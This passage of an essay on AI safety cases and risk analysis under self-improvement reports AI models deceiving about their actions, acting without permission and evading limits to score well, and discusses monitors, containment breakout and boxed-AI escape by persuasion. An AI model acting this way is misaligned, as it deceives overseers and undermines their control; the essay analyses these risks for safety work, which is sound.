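OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The run would stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alarm in time. An automatic stop would have helped in June, when staff received an alarm and let the test continue.

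IT之家 reports a guideline that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, including training data it wrote and answers it scored. A developer that finds a fault in a model could then use these records to determine which successors might have inherited it.

OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Every task in which a model acts as an agent in OpenAI's research systems must have an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The central system that enforces this can stop a model within 35 seconds, and if the system fails, it blocks the models until it works again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to public release.

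Everyone with a veto is an OpenAI employee, but outsiders will examine part of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
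- Demanding tests do not lead models to do so.
- Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. The fourth matters most for a self-improving system, because without it a lack of known attempts might only mean that the models had hidden them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence from its reports if it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders may therefore see a conclusion without all of its supporting evidence.

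### A new argument for every version

A proof that a program is safe applies only to the exact code it was written for. Yampolskiy points out that a self-improving system would need a new proof each time it changed its code, but he suspects that proving slightly modified code safe may be easier than starting from scratch.

When ordinary software changes, it may be enough to recheck only the parts the change affects. If a programmer rewrites one function, and the rest of the program relies only on the results it is supposed to return, a checker can verify only that function. Reviewers could treat a safety case similarly by recording which evidence supports each claim and, after a change, reassessing only the claims it affects.

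This saves no work if little of the old system remains. Yampolskiy himself thinks recursive self-improvement may replace most of the source code from one generation to the next. Even if the code barely changes, training can change nearly every weight in the model.

A small step between versions also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the newer model was more deceptive about its actions and more inclined to go ahead without permission. If OpenAI had relied on its evidence from the earlier model, it would have reached the wrong conclusion about the newer one. Testing the new version separately avoided that mistake but saved no effort.

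Repeating old tests on a new model can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures of kinds that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and wrote new tests before restoring it.

The risk from these problems grows with the number of claims a safety case depends on. Suppose a case holds only if all 30 of its claims are true, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of remaining true in the next version. The chance that all 30 remain true is 74 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, it falls to 21 percent. Reviewers therefore need to know which claims a change could affect, but in a trained model they often can't tell.

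Yampolskiy asks whether the module that verifies new versions of a self-improving system would have to stay the same from one generation to the next. People could examine an unchanging module once and go on trusting it, but it may become too weak to judge much more capable successors. A module that changes needs a proof of its own. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far the system can supply that proof itself. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. A verifier therefore can't prove from its own axioms alone that a successor using the same axioms will never prove something false. People could still check the verifier with stronger axioms, but they would have to accept those axioms without the verifier's help.

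A developer can avoid some of this work by making claims about the laboratory rather than the model. For example, the claim that no model in a cluster can reach the internet might remain true for several versions. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. These attempts are a good test of containment for a successor slightly more capable than the models doing the testing, but weaker evidence for one ten times as capable. A claim about containment also does not cover what the model will do after release.

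The same approach can keep hazard analyses and threat models valid for longer. The STPA map above stays accurate while the agents improve, as long as they can't change who approves what. If they can give themselves new permissions or connections, the analyst has to redraw the map and the STRIDE diagram, possibly before finishing the first versions.

Requiring an approved safety case before every training run would also slow self-improvement. In the runaway example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If people need two months to prepare and check the safety case for each new generation, no doubling can take less than two months. Ability would still grow 64-fold a year, but at a steady pace. The limit would hold only in laboratories that followed the rule, and only while people did the work. Mylius expects language models to take over more of the hazard analysis from human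 experts. If they also wrote and approved the safety cases, the two-month minimum would disappear, and each model would judge whether its replacement was safe.

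## Does a singularity defeat risk analysis?

If AI systems approved their own successors faster than people could check them, people would have to rely on estimates made beforehand. Vinge thought that these estimates, like all our other models, would be useless after a singularity. He had noticed that his fellow science-fiction writers, whose job was to describe the future, increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now placed it in the near future.

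### The argument from unpredictability

The argument that a singularity would defeat risk analysis combines points from several writers:

1. A risk analysis needs a list of scenarios that covers most of the risk.
2. It needs a limit on what the adversary can do.
3. It gets better by learning from failures.
4. A system far above human ability would find scenarios nobody had listed, exceed any limit the analyst had assumed, and perhaps leave no chance of a second attempt.

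If all this is true, risk estimates made beforehand carry no information. A system that analysts rated safe would be just as likely to cause a disaster as one they rated dangerous.

The argument that a superintelligent system may allow no second attempt comes mainly from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Cybersecurity, they argue, tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds. A company that loses customer data can repair the damage and do better next time, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might kill everyone. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) concludes from this contrast that AI safety is "an extreme subset of cybersecurity".

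Many companies tolerate some successful attacks. A former consultant, commenting on the online essay *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, describes firms that treat fraud as a small running cost, although losses a hundred times larger would ruin them. Their approach is reasonable as long as the fraudsters don't suddenly improve.

A standard of zero successful attacks is far stricter than one that tolerates some losses. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. A company might accept the one expected loss, but the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. To lower that to 1 percent, the defender would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.001 percent.

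Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think nobody can reach zero risk. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could refute a claim in that form. Their evidence is a long list of broken safeguards, including bank vaults, but past failures don't show that every vault will fail. A vault has also done its job if it fails only after its owner has emptied it. They concede that developers might at best build a "probabilistically safe system". If so, some designs could be safer than others, and comparing them would be ordinary risk analysis.

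### A vault and a burglar who keeps improving

Suppose an inspector estimates every January how long the best burglar would need to open a bank vault. This year the estimate is 16 hours, and guards pass every two hours, so the vault has a wide margin of safety. But the burglar's skill doubles between inspections, which cuts the time to 8 hours next January, 4 the year after, and 2 the year after that, when he can open the door between patrols.

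Risk analysis still works against this burglar, because an inspector who knows how fast he improves can tell the bank when to replace the door. Now suppose his skill doubles ten times between inspections instead of once. He could then get through the door in 56 seconds, and relying on last January's certificate would be dangerous. He would probably also think of ways in that the inspector never listed, such as persuading the manager to open the door.

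The inspector can still estimate the most gold the burglar could take. Suppose there are 800 bars, weighing 10 tonnes in all, and the burglar can carry two at a time to his van and return in two minutes. Between patrols he can take at most 120 bars, or 15 percent of the gold, however quickly he opens the door. He could beat this limit with a forklift or a bribed guard, but not by getting better at opening locks. A physical limit on outgoing data restricts someone stealing model weights in much the same way.

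### Safeguards that need no list of attacks

Estimating total risk requires a fairly complete list of scenarios, but some safeguards work without one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security.

Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. Schneier is good at imagining attacks. The online post *Security Mindset* quotes his reaction to SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police.

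Yudkowsky thinks that good security also requires removing assumptions. Suppose a programmer wants to protect a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, encrypts it, and then hides the key. An attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly may get every hidden key, even if there are seven. A better programmer stores only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. Someone who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords, so their safety doesn't depend on the programmer having thought of every way to steal the file.

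Even then, Yudkowsky would protect the file in case somebody has secretly broken the hash. The hash also doesn't protect against a program that copies the password from the computer's memory while the user logs in.

Checkers is a purer case because researchers have solved it completely, and Yampolskiy points out that no further improvement in play is possible. A perfect checkers program therefore can't lose to a superintelligence, even though nobody has listed the strategies the superintelligence might use. But the guarantee covers only the game itself, and a superintelligence could still switch off the computer running the program.

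In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend identifying specific risks from rogue agents, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defences against each. They reject the idea that such agents would bring an endless list of risks. Their approach seems workable where there are few harms, even if there are many routes to them. A bank can't list every way into its vault, but it knows that a break-in could lose it gold. The approach fails if a superintelligence causes a kind of harm that nobody thought to defend against.

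### What limits every attacker

No attacker is unlimited, but some of the limits are much firmer than others:

| Limit | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad, a random key as long as the message | An intercepted message reveals nothing but its length | A mathematical proof, provided the key stays secret and nobody reuses it |
| Ordinary ciphers and password hashes | The attacker has to guess | The unproven assumption that no efficient shortcut exists |
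| Energy | The attacker can't try every possible long key | Well-tested physics, but only for computing that erases information, and only if the cipher has no shortcut |
| Computing power | Limits how many copies of an AI system can run, and how fast | The attacker not acquiring more chips or using them more efficiently |
| Physical access | A disconnected machine can't send data or move objects | The designers knowing every connection, and people not acting for the machine |

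The assumption behind ordinary ciphers depends partly on whether P equals NP, which is an open problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Checking a guessed key is easy. If P equals NP, finding the key may be easy too, and most modern encryption would be unsafe in principle. Nearly all experts think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof wouldn't guarantee that a particular cipher is secure, because the cipher could still have a flaw.

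If there is no shortcut, an attacker has to guess the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so trying them all, even with just one bit erased per guess, would take trillions of times the energy that the sun will radiate in its lifetime. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy, but they would still have to make the guesses.

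Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers or other new machines could avoid most limits of this kind. This is right for some widely used encryption, which a large quantum computer could break, but less convincing for guessing a 256-bit key. The best known quantum method still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take one machine around ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

Attackers usually don't try to break the mathematics behind encryption. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker quote Schneier's remark that "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." An AI system that can't break a cipher may still be able to persuade an employee to hand over the key.

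Vinge made a similar objection to physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend a year devising "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom, while only 32 seconds passed for the masters. But the prisoner must wait for the masters to act, and they can limit what they accept. If they take only ten yes-or-no answers a day, the prisoner needs 80 days to send 100 characters of ordinary text, so the masters also get very little help. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it less capable, and that competition would favour the freer, more dangerous versions.

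### Warnings and second attempts

If AI progress is gradual, people may be able to learn from failures before any single one is fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the continuity hypothesis and think the 2026 incidents support it. Their 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes an AI system's ability from its power, meaning its capacity to change the world. Even a very capable system has little power without money, machines, permissions or people to act for it, and others can refuse to provide these.

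The distinction is useful because a developer can control an agent's permissions more easily than its ability. But ability can bring power, since a capable system can earn money or persuade people, and companies willingly give useful agents more access. The gap between ability and power is also unusually small in cybersecurity, because skill alone can be enough to gain access to a connected computer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out autonomously.

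A capable and patient AI system might give no warning before it acts, because the faster it improves, the less it loses by waiting. A burglar whose skill doubles every year is in a similar position. He gains little by attempting the vault while he has only an even chance, and a failed attempt would alert the bank. A world with many AI systems is safer in this respect, because some will probably act early and badly, as OpenAI's agents did. Analysts can learn from these failures what such systems might attempt, but they can't learn what a more patient system is planning.

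Vinge expected the event that set off the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add that a person can play a human-level AI in tests, but they see no realistic way to simulate a superhuman one.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes between catastrophes, which humanity could eventually recover from, and existential disasters, which it could not. By definition, humanity cannot learn from an existential disaster. That is a strong reason for prevention, but it does not determine whether smaller failures will come first. If they do, people still have to respond before the next generation of AI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still unclear whether the strong public reaction to the 2026 incidents will change how companies behave.

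### Is machine learning like computer security?

Yudkowsky thinks the security mindset applies even to an AI system that isn't malicious. He imagines a program that accepts a one-kilobyte message, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and goes wrong on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Random messages arriving at a billion a second would never hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the attacker's search rather than the hostility. An AI system that searches hard for a high score could also push its surroundings into states that nobody planned for.

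Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who are optimistic about AI, object to this way of thinking. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.

Pope argues that machine learning behaves unlike security engineering. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, while swapping neighbouring layers of a language model often does little harm. He also thinks that training usually has no opponent. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 percent of the time, no adversary within the training process is trying to defeat it. Pope accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be an adversary, and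 that users already attack models. He wants developers to avoid creating a hostile system, and he doesn't regard that task as a contest with an adversary.

Belrose stresses developers' control over a model's insides. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, she says their arguments should hold for many kinds of advanced AI, as long as developers use "white-box optimization", which adjusts the weights directly, instead of relying on external rewards and punishments.

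*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. On the point about adversaries, Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online reference article, argues that to create an AI that isn't an adversary, developers still have to ask whether it could get more of what it pursues in some clever, unexpected way.

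The Hugging Face attack supports this reply, because the agents were only trying to get a good test score. OpenAI's training had also rewarded agents for getting around limits, so training can weaken a safeguard without anyone plotting against it. Pope's argument is still a good reason not to assume every model will turn hostile. But cyber risk still involves adversaries, because criminals and spies will attack systems however well the AI behaves.

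The optimists also question the evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. The vault is also a parable, and it can't show how likely a runaway is. But nobody can have direct evidence about a superintelligence before one exists, so the optimists have to extrapolate as well.

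### What people can decide without an estimate

People often conclude from the argument from unpredictability both that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster and that nobody can usefully decide anything about it. The second does not follow from the first. In the vault example, the inspector can't say how likely a burglary is next year, but the bank can still limit its possible loss by moving half the gold elsewhere.

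Suppose l is the chance of a disaster by some route on the analyst's list, and u is the chance of one by an unlisted route. If the two are independent, the total chance is:

P = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − u)

Safeguards that cut l from 50 to 5 percent then have these effects:

| Chance by an unlisted route | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 24% |
| 90% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

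The safeguards are worthless only if an unlisted route is certain to succeed, and claiming to know this means making a very confident prediction about a supposedly unpredictable system. If the probability that such a route succeeds is unknown, the safeguards may help a lot or a little. They could still do harm by adding weaknesses or making people overconfident.

Some decisions need only a rough bound. Suppose delaying a training run would cost $2 billion and might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Experts who disagree about whether the reduction is 1 point or 20 can all support the delay, although someone who expects no reduction would not.

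Yudkowsky suggests designing systems so that safety doesn't depend on guessing the speed of self-improvement. His example is an AI that measures its own progress, suspends itself after a set amount, and waits for a programmer to check the result. It should also need a person's approval before using a new ability, since a person may be too slow to veto it. If it works as intended, the pause protects people whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond. But the pause requires a measure of improvement that the AI can't fool and a suspension mechanism that it can't bypass. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky warns that builders of a very new kind of system may have to invent their own best practices.

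Vinge thought people should keep planning. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) described what follows a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances, a milder claim than saying that all models must be discarded. He advised programmers to distrust single forecasts, work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, while admitting that this would miss some surprises. In one scenario, every semiconductor fails. Vinge called this risk catastrophic but unquantifiable, yet still suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because doing so would be cheap and they might save civilisation.

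Without reliable probabilities, however, an analyst can't say how much protection is enough, set a fair insurance premium, or choose between two expensive safeguards against different dangers. A developer also can't show that the remaining risk is below an agreed limit. Whether the developer can go ahead then depends on who has the burden of proof. It can't if it must show that a runaway would be acceptably safe, but it can if a regulator must show that a runaway would be dangerous.

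Placing the burden on developers seems right when a mistake might be irreversible, but it works only if the rule binds all of them. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see no way to enforce a ban on general AI, and Vinge thought that forbidding such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. If they are right, another developer could still start a runaway even if one careful developer avoided doing so, and the hospital would still need its offline backup.
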